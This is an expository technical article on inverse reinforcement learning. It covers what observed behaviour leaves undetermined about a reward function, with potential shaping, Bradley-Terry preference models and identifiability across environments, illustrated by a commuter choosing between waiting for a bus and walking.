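# Inferring rewards from behaviour: what choices leave undetermined, and whether choice speed reveals preference strength

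## What does it mean to infer a reward function from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what an agent wants from what it does. The agent might be a driver on a motorway, a mouse in a maze, or a person picking the better of two chatbot answers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, a number that scores each step, and a program learns to get the highest total it can. In the inverse problem, an observer sees the behaviour and has to reconstruct the reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known success in which researchers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

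Many different rewards usually fit the same behaviour, so researchers have looked for further evidence to choose between them, such as how long a person takes to decide. The faster someone chooses, the stronger their preference may be.

### States, actions and rewards

A commuter at a bus stop after work can wait or walk home. The usual formal description of such a situation is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (here "at the stop" and "at home") and a set of actions ("wait" and "walk"). Transition probabilities $T(s'|s,a)$ give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In this example, every five minutes of waiting bring a 50% chance that the bus comes and takes her home, while walking gets her home for certain. The reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state and action, here −1 for five minutes of waiting, −3 for the walk, and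 0 once she is home. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, here 0.9, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$.

A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability with which the agent takes each action in each state. The value function of a policy is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from a state onward:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

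If the commuter always waits, her value $v$ at the stop satisfies $v = -1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac12 \times v$, because half the time she is still at the stop five minutes later. This gives $v \approx -1.82$. Walking gives −3, so her best choice is to wait.

### The inverse problem and its ancestors

An observer knows the streets and how the bus tends to run, but not the two rewards. The observer watches the commuter wait evening after evening and has to work out how much she minds waiting and how much she minds walking. In the standard form of the problem, the observer knows the policy and everything in the decision process except the reward function.

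Russell (1998) introduced the problem to machine-learning researchers in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to Arora and Doshi, it was attractive partly as a way to model humans and animals, whose rewards are hard to write down by hand. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell gave the problem its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They found what they called degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always belongs to this set, since it makes every policy optimal. They proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy most clearly outperforms the alternatives. This is a sensible way to choose among the candidates, but it provides no evidence that the chosen reward is the true one.

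Control engineers had met the same difficulty in the 1960s. Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by watching an optimal controller. In a report for NASA, *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) asked what criterion a human operator optimises, if the operator steers a machine optimally. They pointed out that any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal under some loss function, so they ruled out in advance the criteria that no control engineer would accept. Their data were inconclusive, though some trends were consistent with operators optimising.

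According to the entry on *Preferences* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states, but economists have largely not gone that far. The more modest practice of inferring preferences from choices is called revealed preference. By 1978 Thomas Sargent was studying a version in which choices unfold over time, using data on labour demand.

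### How an agent turns rewards into choices

An observer can infer nothing without some assumption about how the reward produces the behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model. The common ones all use the value of an action, which is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, if the agent chooses as well as possible from then on:

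$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s').$$

Here $V^*$ is the value function of the best policy. For the commuter, $Q^*$ is −1.82 for waiting and −3 for walking.

A perfectly optimal agent only ever takes an action with the highest value:

$$\pi(a|s) > 0 \quad \text{only if} \quad a \in \arg\max_{a'} Q^*(s,a').$$

Such a commuter waits every evening. People are not that consistent, and watching her would also reveal rather little about her rewards, since she would wait just as reliably if the reward for walking were −30 instead of −3.

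A Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes, and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q^*(s,a)/\lambda\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q^*(s,a')/\lambda\right)}.$$

The temperature $\lambda$ sets how noisy the choices are. At $\lambda = 1$ the commuter waits on about 77% of occasions. As $\lambda$ falls towards zero she becomes the perfect optimiser, and at a very high $\lambda$ she chooses almost at random. The noise helps the observer because how often she lapses depends on how bad walking is.

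A close relative is the entropy-regularised agent, which maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big(R(s_t,a_t) + \lambda H\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big)\right],$$

where $H$ is the Shannon entropy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The best policy for this agent has the same exponential form as before, but with "soft" values in place of $Q^*$. These count the future bonuses too: in the formula for $Q^*$, one replaces $V^*(s')$ by $\lambda \log \sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s',a')/\lambda)$. The entropy-regularised commuter waits about 80% of the time instead of 77%, because waiting often leaves her at the stop with a choice still open, and open choices earn the bonus. Skalse and Abate defend the model as a picture of limited rationality. A fallible traveller may well prefer a direct train to a slightly faster journey with several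 connections to miss. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the approach built on this agent as the most popular formulation of the inverse problem at the time. Writers often use one name for both agents, which does no harm when a choice has no later consequences, since the two formulas then agree.

A one-off choice between two options is exactly that case. Write $u_A$ and $u_B$ for the utilities of the options (their values to the person choosing). The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry set out in 1952, is then

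$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(u_A - u_B)\right)}.$$

This is the Boltzmann formula with two actions and a temperature of 1. Equal utilities give a 50% chance of choosing A, a difference of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

### Learning from annotators' comparisons

Developers of AI systems rely on the Bradley–Terry model when they train on human judgements. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human annotator picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single score $r(x,y)$, which plays the part of the utility. Training adjusts this network so as to make the annotators' recorded picks as probable as possible. For each pair, it reduces

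$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\right)\right)}.$$

If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.5, the model assigns only a 62% probability to the annotator's choice, and training pushes the two scores further apart. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, including answers to prompts no annotator saw. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

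### Order and strength

A single choice of A over B is evidence that a person ranks A above B, but it carries almost no information about preference strength, the size of the difference $u_A - u_B$. Preference strength matters a great deal under risk but hardly matters when outcomes are certain, because then a person who knows which option she likes best can take it.

The commuter reaches the stop late one evening, when there is an 80% chance that the last bus is still to come. She prefers riding home to walking home at once, and prefers walking at once to waiting in vain and then walking. If the ride has a utility of 1 and the wasted wait has a utility of 0, the expected utility of waiting is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$. She should therefore wait if walking at once has a utility of 0.5, but walk if it has a utility of 0.9. Her ranking of the three outcomes is the same in both cases,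 so an observer who knows only the ranking cannot tell whether she will wait or walk.

Economists once hoped to do without strengths of preference. Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that social scientists should study only the order of preferences, since nobody could measure quantities of pleasure accurately. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, brought strengths back through the study of risk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern valued an uncertain prospect by averaging the utilities of its outcomes. Quiggin (2002) notes in *Expected utility* that this works only for cardinal utilities, whose differences are meaningful. An observer can use the same idea to measure these utilities, by varying the chance of the bus until the commuter no longer cares whether she waits or walks. If that happens at 70%, walking at once has a utility of 0.7 on her scale. This number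 comes from her choices between gambles, and von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves denied that its cardinal nature had any normative significance.

A reward function needs to represent preference strength for the same reason. When chance affects what happens next, the value of an action is an average over its possible outcomes, so a learned reward can rank every outcome correctly and still lead an agent to take gambles that the person would refuse.

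Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often a person chooses one option over another indicates the strength of the preference. If they pick A 73 times in 100, that suggests a reward difference of about 1. But this estimate requires repeated choices between the same two options, and it assumes a noise level. With a temperature of one half instead of 1, the same 73% would mean a difference of one half. Decision times are appealing because every choice has one, even a choice that a person makes only once.

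### What unlimited data would settle

An observer may not know an agent's reward function because she has seen too little behaviour, or because no amount of behaviour would determine it. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind determine it uniquely, and partially identifiable if such data only narrow it to a set. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) separates these two problems. The observer can estimate the policy, meaning the probability of each action in each state, by dividing the number of times the agent took an action in a state by the number of times it was in that state. With enough visits to every state, this ratio converges to the true probability. After ten evenings the observer has a rough idea of how often the commuter waits, and after ten thousand an excellent one. The inverse problem proper is to infer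 the reward once the policy is known exactly.

Skalse and Abate put this in general terms by treating a source of data as a function $f$ that turns a reward function into what the observer sees in the long run. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no method that relies on this data alone can tell $R_1$ from $R_2$. For example, if the perfectly optimal commuter's cost of waiting is fixed at 1, her policy of always waiting fits any walking cost above 1.82, such as 3 or 10. Observing her for more evenings at the same stop would not narrow that range.

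Some of the ambiguity that behaviour leaves about a reward function is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare rescaling a reward to counting in cents instead of dollars. An optimal agent behaves identically either way, in every environment. Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to use the reward for.

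### Imitation and prediction

Any reward that fits the commuter's behaviour is enough to copy the commuter at this stop. Abbeel and Ng use this fact in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Their algorithm produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, although it may never recover that reward. Skalse and Abate similarly conclude that, for the standard behavioural models, the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the learned reward is used only in the environment it came from, but that the reward is not guaranteed to work in a new one.

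Predicting behaviour in a changed environment requires more than a pattern fitted to past behaviour. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that people's decision rules shift when their conditions shift, so such a pattern can fail just when a government changes its policy. Russell gave a similar reason for learning rewards. Even a small change in the transition probabilities can make a copied policy useless, whereas the reward function carries over.

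An observer needs the right reward function to predict how the commuter will respond to a change, though. Suppose the bus company cuts the service, so the chance of a bus in any five minutes falls from one half to one quarter. Always waiting is now worth about −3.08 to her and walking is still worth −3, so if she is a perfect optimiser she starts to walk. An imitator who copied her old policy keeps waiting. Walking costs of 3 and 10 both fitted what she did every evening under the old timetable, but an observer who had inferred 3 predicts the switch, while one who had inferred 10 predicts that she will stay at the stop.

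## Which reward functions explain the same behaviour?

In a simple example, a perfect optimiser can "stay" or "switch" in each of two states, 1 and 2. An observer sees that it always goes to state 2 and remains there. If the reward depends only on the current state, the observer can conclude only that state 2 is at least as rewarding as state 1. With rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ and a discount factor of 0.9, staying in state 2 for ever is worth $10r_2$, while starting in state 1 and switching at once is worth $r_1 + 9r_2$. The behaviour is optimal whenever the first value is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to $r_2 \ge r_1$. Half of all possible pairs of rewards satisfy this condition.

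In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out the same test for any finite environment with rewards of this kind. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives it by comparing the values of the actions in each state. The reward for being in the current state is the same whatever the agent does, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is a condition on where the actions lead. If $a_1$ is the action the observer saw in state $s$, then for every other action $a$

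$$\sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a_1)\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

The values themselves depend on the rewards in a simple way. Collect the rewards in a vector $R$, and the transition probabilities in matrices, $P_1$ for the observed actions and $P_a$ for action $a$. Then $V = R + \gamma P_1 V$, so $V = (I - \gamma P_1)^{-1}R$, and the test becomes

$$(P_1 - P_a)(I - \gamma P_1)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

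These inequalities are linear with zero on the right, so multiplying a solution by a positive number or adding two solutions gives another solution. A constant reward makes both sides of every inequality zero, so every policy is optimal under it.

Even more reward functions fit the same behaviour if the reward can also depend on the action. Cao and colleagues mention one that gives the agent a positive reward for each observed action and zero for any other. The positive reward should be the same in every state, since otherwise the agent might give up a small reward to reach a state with a larger one. If it is the same, the function fits any policy that picks one action per state, because it amounts to assuming that the agent wants to do exactly what it does.

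### Bonuses that cancel along a path

Designers of reinforcement-learning agents met the same freedom from the other side. They often add bonuses to a reward to help an agent learn faster, and some bonuses backfire. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, retells the case of an agent that drove in circles, because it could collect its bonus again on every lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, any number for each state. The agent receives the potential of each state it reaches, discounted by one step, and pays back the potential of the state it leaves:

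$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is potential shaping. Along a path through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ the bonuses add up to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the first bracket cancels with the matching term in the second, and later brackets cancel the same way. After $n$ steps only $-\Phi(s_0)$ and $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ are left, and discounting takes the second term to zero as $n$ grows. Every path from a given starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount, so driving in circles earns nothing extra. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* give the result as $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change.

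For the commuter at the bus stop, waiting five minutes had a reward of −1 and walking home −3, and the stop was worth −1.82 to her. If home has a potential of 0 and the stop −1.82, then each time she waits she gains 1.82 for leaving the state and loses an average of $0.9 \times \tfrac12 \times 1.82 = 0.82$ for returning to it. Her average reward becomes $-1 + 1.82 - 0.82 = 0$ for waiting and $-3 + 1.82 = -1.18$ for walking. If the stop's potential is −3 instead, these become 0.65 and 0.

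Waiting beats walking by 1.18 under all three rewards, so she behaves the same way under each, whether she is a perfect optimiser or Boltzmann-rational. Even an observer who knows that being at home has a reward of 0 and watches her forever cannot tell whether she dislikes waiting, is indifferent to it or enjoys it.

Watching her while she was still learning her way around might not reveal the difference. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent that learns with shaping bonuses makes the same updates as one that learns without them but starts from action-value estimates that already include the potential. For a broad class of policies, the two agents' behaviour is indistinguishable. So a newcomer who enjoys waiting and arrives with neutral expectations could learn in the same way as one who dislikes waiting and expects the stop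 to be bad.

### Every reward that fits a noisy agent

Ng and colleagues showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, rescaling and potential shaping are the only changes to a reward that are sure to preserve the optimal policies. In a single known environment, other changes can preserve them too. For example, raising the commuter's penalty for walking from 3 to 10 is neither a rescaling nor potential shaping, but she still waits under the old timetable.

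For the entropy-regularised agent, Cao and colleagues give the complete list of rewards that fit a policy in a given environment. Take any policy $\pi$ that uses every action with positive probability, and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Their Theorem 1 states that there is exactly one reward under which $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $v$ is its value function:

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) \;-\; \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,v(s') \;+\; v(s).$$

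One half of the proof shows that every reward that fits must have this form. The agent's policy is $\pi(a|s) = \exp\big((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda\big)$, where $Q$ and $V$ are the soft values. Taking logarithms gives $Q(s,a) = V(s) + \lambda\log\pi(a|s)$. By definition, $Q(s,a)$ also equals $R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the reward gives the formula, with $V$ in place of $v$.

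The other half has to show that $v$ really is free. Someone who makes up a $v$ and computes the reward from it needs to know that the agent's true value function will turn out to be $v$ and not something else. Let $g(s)$ be the gap between the two, divided by $\lambda$. Substituting the made-up reward into the equation for the soft values gives

$$e^{g(s)} = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, \exp\Big(\gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, g(s')\Big).$$

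The right-hand side is an average, so it cannot exceed $e^{\gamma \max g}$. Applying this bound at the state with the largest gap shows that the largest gap is at most $\gamma$ times itself. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, the largest gap cannot be positive. The same argument at the state with the smallest gap shows that the smallest gap cannot be negative, so the gap is zero at every state.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. A policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves $n$ numbers undetermined, the values $v(s)$, one for each state. The behaviour shows how much better one action is than another overall, but not how much of that advantage is immediate reward and how much comes from reaching a better state.

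Any two rewards on the list differ by potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states. If their value functions are $v$ and $w$, the potential that leads from the first to the second is $v - w$. An algorithm that returns a single reward has to pick one from the list. According to Cao and colleagues, many methods tacitly assume that the agent is myopic, treating the value function as constant so that the action probabilities reflect only immediate rewards.

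### Two rewards for one coin-flipping agent

The formula is easy to try out on the two states from the beginning of the section. This time the agent is entropy-regularised, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$, and in each state it stays half the time and switches half the time. The first term of the formula is then $\log 0.5 = -0.69$ everywhere. Two choices of $v$, written as the value of state 1 followed by the value of state 2, give these rewards:

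| State and action | Reward for $v = (0, 0)$ | Reward for $v = (1, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, stay | −0.69 | −0.69 − 0.9 + 1 = −0.59 |
| State 1, switch | −0.69 | −0.69 − 0 + 1 = 0.31 |
| State 2, stay | −0.69 | −0.69 − 0 + 0 = −0.69 |
| State 2, switch | −0.69 | −0.69 − 0.9 + 0 = −1.59 |

With the first reward, the agent is equally likely to stay or switch because both actions give the same reward and both states have the same value. (The constant −0.69 exactly offsets the bonus for choosing at random, so both values are 0.) With the second reward, it is equally likely to stay or switch because differences in immediate reward and future value cancel out. State 1 is worth 1 more than state 2, or 0.9 more after a step of discounting, but switching away from it gives 0.9 more immediate reward than staying. In state 2, switching gives 0.9 less immediate reward than staying but leads to the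 better state.

Now suppose the environment changes so that both actions in state 1 leave the agent in state 1. Its choice there no longer affects its future, so only the immediate rewards matter. Under the first reward function, the agent continues to choose each action half the time. Under the second, "switch" still gives 0.9 more reward than "stay" but no longer moves the agent to a worse state, so the agent chooses it with odds of $e^{0.9}$ to 1, or about 71% of the time.

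By changing $v$, the observer can predict any probability of switching between 0 and 1 in state 1, because the immediate advantage of switching there is always $0.9 \times (v(1) - v(2))$. Even unlimited data from the old environment would be compatible with every choice of $v$.

An observer could reduce this ambiguity by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. "Stay" and "switch" would then have to give the same reward in state 1, which forces $v(1) = v(2)$ and leaves only constant rewards. Behaviour can sometimes refute this assumption, since Cao and colleagues show that some policies fit no reward of that kind. But it cannot confirm the assumption, because the coin-flipping agent's behaviour also fits rewards that depend on the action.

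### What different kinds of data leave open

How much ambiguity remains depends on what the observer sees. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) sets out a way to compare sources of data, which Skalse and Abate later extended. The method represents each source as a function $f$ from reward functions to the data they produce. Two reward functions are in the same group if they produce the same data, and this grouping is called the invariance partition of $f$. With unlimited data, the observer can identify the group that contains the true reward function, but not which member of the group it is.

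An intended use of the reward is a function too. Someone who wants the best policy has a function $g$ that turns a reward into a policy, and $g$ has an invariance partition of its own: rewards in the same group are interchangeable for that purpose. The use tolerates the ambiguity in the data if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2) \quad \text{for all } R_1, R_2,$$

in other words, if each group of $f$ lies entirely within a group of $g$. Further processing of the data never helps. If two rewards give the same action values, they also give the same policy and the same behaviour, and whatever else one computes from those values will not separate them.

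Skalse and colleagues let the reward also depend on the next state, so the reward for waiting at the stop can differ depending on whether the bus comes. This adds an ambiguity that is absent from Cao and colleagues' setup, because the commuter's choices depend only on the average reward for waiting. If the bus has a 50% chance of coming, an average of −1 could come from a reward of −1 in both cases, or from 0 when the bus comes and −2 when it doesn't.

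A perfect optimiser's actions narrow down the reward the least. To construct a reward that fits them, one can choose any value for each state, set the average reward of every optimal action so that it achieves exactly that value, and let each other action fall short by any amount. This assumes that the agent sometimes takes every optimal action, so that an action it never takes must be worse. Without that assumption, the zero reward would also fit, because an agent with nothing to gain might happen to do the same thing every time. An optimal agent may also never enter some states, and then its path reveals little about the rewards there, except that going there would not have been an improvement.

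If the observer knows a Boltzmann-rational agent's temperature, which fixes the scale of its rewards, the frequency of the agent's lapses reveals how far each action falls short of the best one. The observer still can't detect potential shaping or tell how an action's average reward is divided among its possible outcomes. The same two ambiguities remain for an entropy-regularised agent. Both kinds of agent eventually try every action, so an observer eventually sees them in every state they can reach.

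An annotator can also compare two trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Suppose the annotator chooses according to total discounted reward, with Boltzmann-type errors. If every trajectory continues forever from its starting state $s_0$, potential shaping with potential $\Phi$ lowers each total by $\Phi(s_0)$. This changes the annotator's choice probabilities if $\Phi$ differs between starting states, but not if it is the same at all of them. A policy cannot reveal such a difference, because an agent never chooses where to start. In the two-state example, the first reward gives all trajectories the same total, while the second gives those from state 1 a total that is higher by 1. At a temperature of 1, an annotator with the first reward would choose at random, and one with the second would prefer a trajectory from state 1 to one from state 2 in 73% of cases.

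Comparisons of short fragments can settle even more. If an annotator compares a single step with no step at all, and prefers the step with probability $p$, the reward for that step is

$$\lambda \log \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With enough such comparisons, the reward for every transition that can happen is identifiable, but only if some of them compare a clip with nothing. If the annotator only saw clips of equal length, adding the same constant to the reward for every step would not change any of their answers.

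An annotator who never makes a mistake reveals less about the rewards than one who does, because flawless comparisons show only the order of the trajectories. How much this order reveals depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, where the first action has a reward of 1 and the second has a reward of $1 + \gamma$. Taking the first action twice gives the same return as taking the second once, so a flawless annotator who reports this tie determines the ratio of the two rewards. In an environment without such sequences to compare, one could stretch the positive rewards almost at will without changing any comparison. Flawless choices between gambles over trajectories do reveal relative strengths of preference, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument.

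The table sets out the results of Skalse and colleagues. It leaves aside rewards for transitions that can never happen.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | The value of each state, how far inferior actions fall short, and the division of average rewards among outcomes |
| Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised policy, known temperature | Potential shaping, and the division of average rewards among outcomes |
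| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, known temperature | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments, known temperature | Nothing |
| Flawless comparisons of fragments | The scale at least, and in some environments everything except order and sign |
| Flawless choices between gambles over whole trajectories | The scale, and potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states |

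The results in the noisy rows depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of error would not reveal the size of a difference in this way.

### When the leftover ambiguity is harmless

Data from a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised agent are enough to learn a reward for training another agent in the same environment, provided the observer correctly models how that agent chooses. Shaping changes every policy's expected total reward by the same amount, because all policies share the same distribution of starting states. Redistributing reward without changing its average leaves every expected total unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ only by these two changes and a positive rescaling. The learned reward therefore ranks all policies in the same order as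 the true reward.

The behaviour of a perfect optimiser is only guaranteed to show which policy is best, not how the others rank. If the commuter could also take a taxi and always waits for the bus, an observer learns that walking and the taxi are both worse, but not which is worst. This does no harm as long as the new agent finds the best policy. Skalse and colleagues note that in practice reinforcement learning often does not find it, and then the order of the remaining policies matters. An agent that failed to learn to wait might take a taxi when the commuter would much rather have walked.

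Flawless comparisons can fail even at finding the best policy when outcomes are uncertain, as with the last bus of the evening.

The guarantees no longer hold once the environment changes. Suppose again that the bus company cuts the chance of a bus in any five minutes from 50% to 25%. If waiting has a reward of 0 when the bus comes and −2 when it doesn't, the average falls from −1 to −1.5, waiting is worth −4.62, and the commuter should walk, which has a reward of −3. If the rewards for waiting are the other way round, the average rises to −0.5, waiting is worth −1.54, and she should wait. Both reward functions fitted her old behaviour perfectly. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the old behaviour can have any average in the new environment, because the old and new averages are two different equations in the same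 unknown rewards, and one can always solve both together.

The change in probability can be tiny. A reward of 999 when the bus comes and −1,001 when it fails to come also averages −1 at a 50% chance, but it averages −21 at 49%. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies alike, to 1. They find that after any change in the transition probabilities, however slight, the rewards that fit the behaviour include pairs whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. This is a worst case. The commuter's behaviour does not rule out the bus reward above, but a sensible observer would discard it based on prior beliefs, since hardly anyone would believe that a commuter feels a thousand times more strongly about a single bus than about five minutes of waiting.

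Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and the action removes this freedom but still leaves a free value for each state. In the two-state example, those free values were enough to make the prediction worthless.

Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem, because bonuses that cancel at one discount factor don't cancel at another. With a potential of −10 at the stop, the commuter's rewards become 4.5 for waiting and 7 for walking. At a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 8.18 and beats walking by 1.18, the same margin as with the original rewards. At 0.5, waiting is worth 6, less than the 7 for walking, so a less patient commuter with these rewards would walk, although she would still wait with the original rewards of −1 and −3. Skalse and Abate show that transferring rewards to a different discount factor is never safe, except in environments where actions have no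 influence on what happens next.

The ambiguity can be a problem even if nothing changes for observers who want to know what a person cares about and have no agent to train. The reward with no penalty for waiting and the reward with a penalty of 1 are at distance 0 on Skalse and Abate's scale, because they rank all policies the same way. This works for an engineer who wants to automate the trip home, but it is of little use to a bus company that wants to know how much passengers mind waiting.

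Skalse and colleagues show that combining two data sources narrows down the reward function more than either source does alone, if each can distinguish some reward functions that the other cannot. But within a single environment, most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities, so they see more promise in data from several environments.

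## Can behaviour in several environments pin the reward down?

Cutting the bus service can reveal how much the commuter minds waiting. Suppose she is entropy-regularised with a temperature of 1, and the observer knows that being at home has a reward and a value of 0. While the bus has a 50% chance of coming in any five minutes, she waits 79.7% of the time and walks 20.3% of the time. After the company cuts the chance to 25%, she waits 67.6% of the time and walks 32.4%. The observer doesn't know the value of the stop to her before the cut, $v$, or after it, $u$. But her rewards have not changed, so the formula that derives them from a policy and a value function must give the same answer both times. For walking, this means

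$$\log 0.203 + v = \log 0.324 + u,$$

and for waiting,

$$\log 0.797 + 0.55\,v = \log 0.676 + 0.325\,u.$$

The factors 0.55 and 0.325 are $1 - 0.9 \times \tfrac12$ and $1 - 0.9 \times \tfrac34$, because she may still be at the stop five minutes later. The only solution is $v \approx -1.41$ and $u \approx -1.87$. Substituting either value back gives a reward of −1 for waiting and −3 for walking, which are her true rewards. The old timetable alone was compatible with any $v$.

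The temperature again sets the scale of the reward, so an observer who didn't know the temperature would learn only that walking is three times as bad as waiting.

### When two environments are enough

The same method works for any two environments with the same states and actions, if the agent has the same reward function and temperature in both. Each state and action gives one equation:

$$\big(v_1(s) - \gamma_1\,\bar v_1(s,a)\big) - \big(v_2(s) - \gamma_2\,\bar v_2(s,a)\big) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi_2(a|s)}{\pi_1(a|s)}.$$

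Here $\bar v_1(s,a)$ is the average value, in the first environment, of the states that action $a$ can lead to from $s$, and $\bar v_2(s,a)$ is the same average in the second. The observer knows everything in the equation except the two value functions. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ linear equations for $2n$ unknowns. These equations can never determine the reward completely, because adding a constant to every reward changes no choices. In the commuter's case, the observer's knowledge about home determined that constant.

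Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if, with zero on the right-hand side, the equations have only constant solutions. They prove that the two policies then determine the reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. Write $T_a^1$ and $T_a^2$ for the transition matrices of action $a$ in the two environments, and stack the equations for all actions:

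$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n - 1.$$

The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this condition holds. Each further expert (an agent that chooses optimally for the shared reward) adds a block of equations and raises the required rank by $n$.

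Environments often pass the rank test if they differ at all in how actions work. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random cases with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. Two versions of a 100-square grid also passed, where the agent's moves went astray with probability 0.4 in one and 0.2 in the other.

Changing only the discount factor can work too, since a less patient agent gives more weight to immediate rewards. The test then reduces to whether the differences between the actions' transition matrices have rank $n-1$. Rolland and colleagues give a case with three states and two actions where this fails. The table shows the agent's chances of landing in states 1, 2 and 3, in that order:

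| Current state | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 50%, 20%, 30% | 30%, 40%, 30% |
| State 2 | 30%, 50%, 20% | 70%, 10%, 20% |
| State 3 | 0%, 50%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

Both actions give the same chance of landing in state 3, whichever state the agent is in. Its choices therefore reveal nothing about how good it is to land there rather than elsewhere, however patient the agent is. The stacked matrix has rank 4 instead of 5. Here, knowing the agent's behaviour under two discount factors isn't even enough to predict its behaviour under a third.

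### Things the agent cannot influence

Suppose rain makes the commuter miserable wherever she is. She can't stop the rain, so this misery lowers the value of all her options equally. An observer can learn that rain makes walking less attractive compared with waiting, but not how much she dislikes rain in itself.

Rolland and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever the environment contains a variable, such as the weather, that evolves independently of the agent's actions and of everything else. Adding a constant to every reward on rainy days changes no one's behaviour. No number of experts can therefore identify the reward, even up to a constant, and even if it rains more often in some environments than in others. Many realistic problems contain such variables, including customer demand and stock prices.

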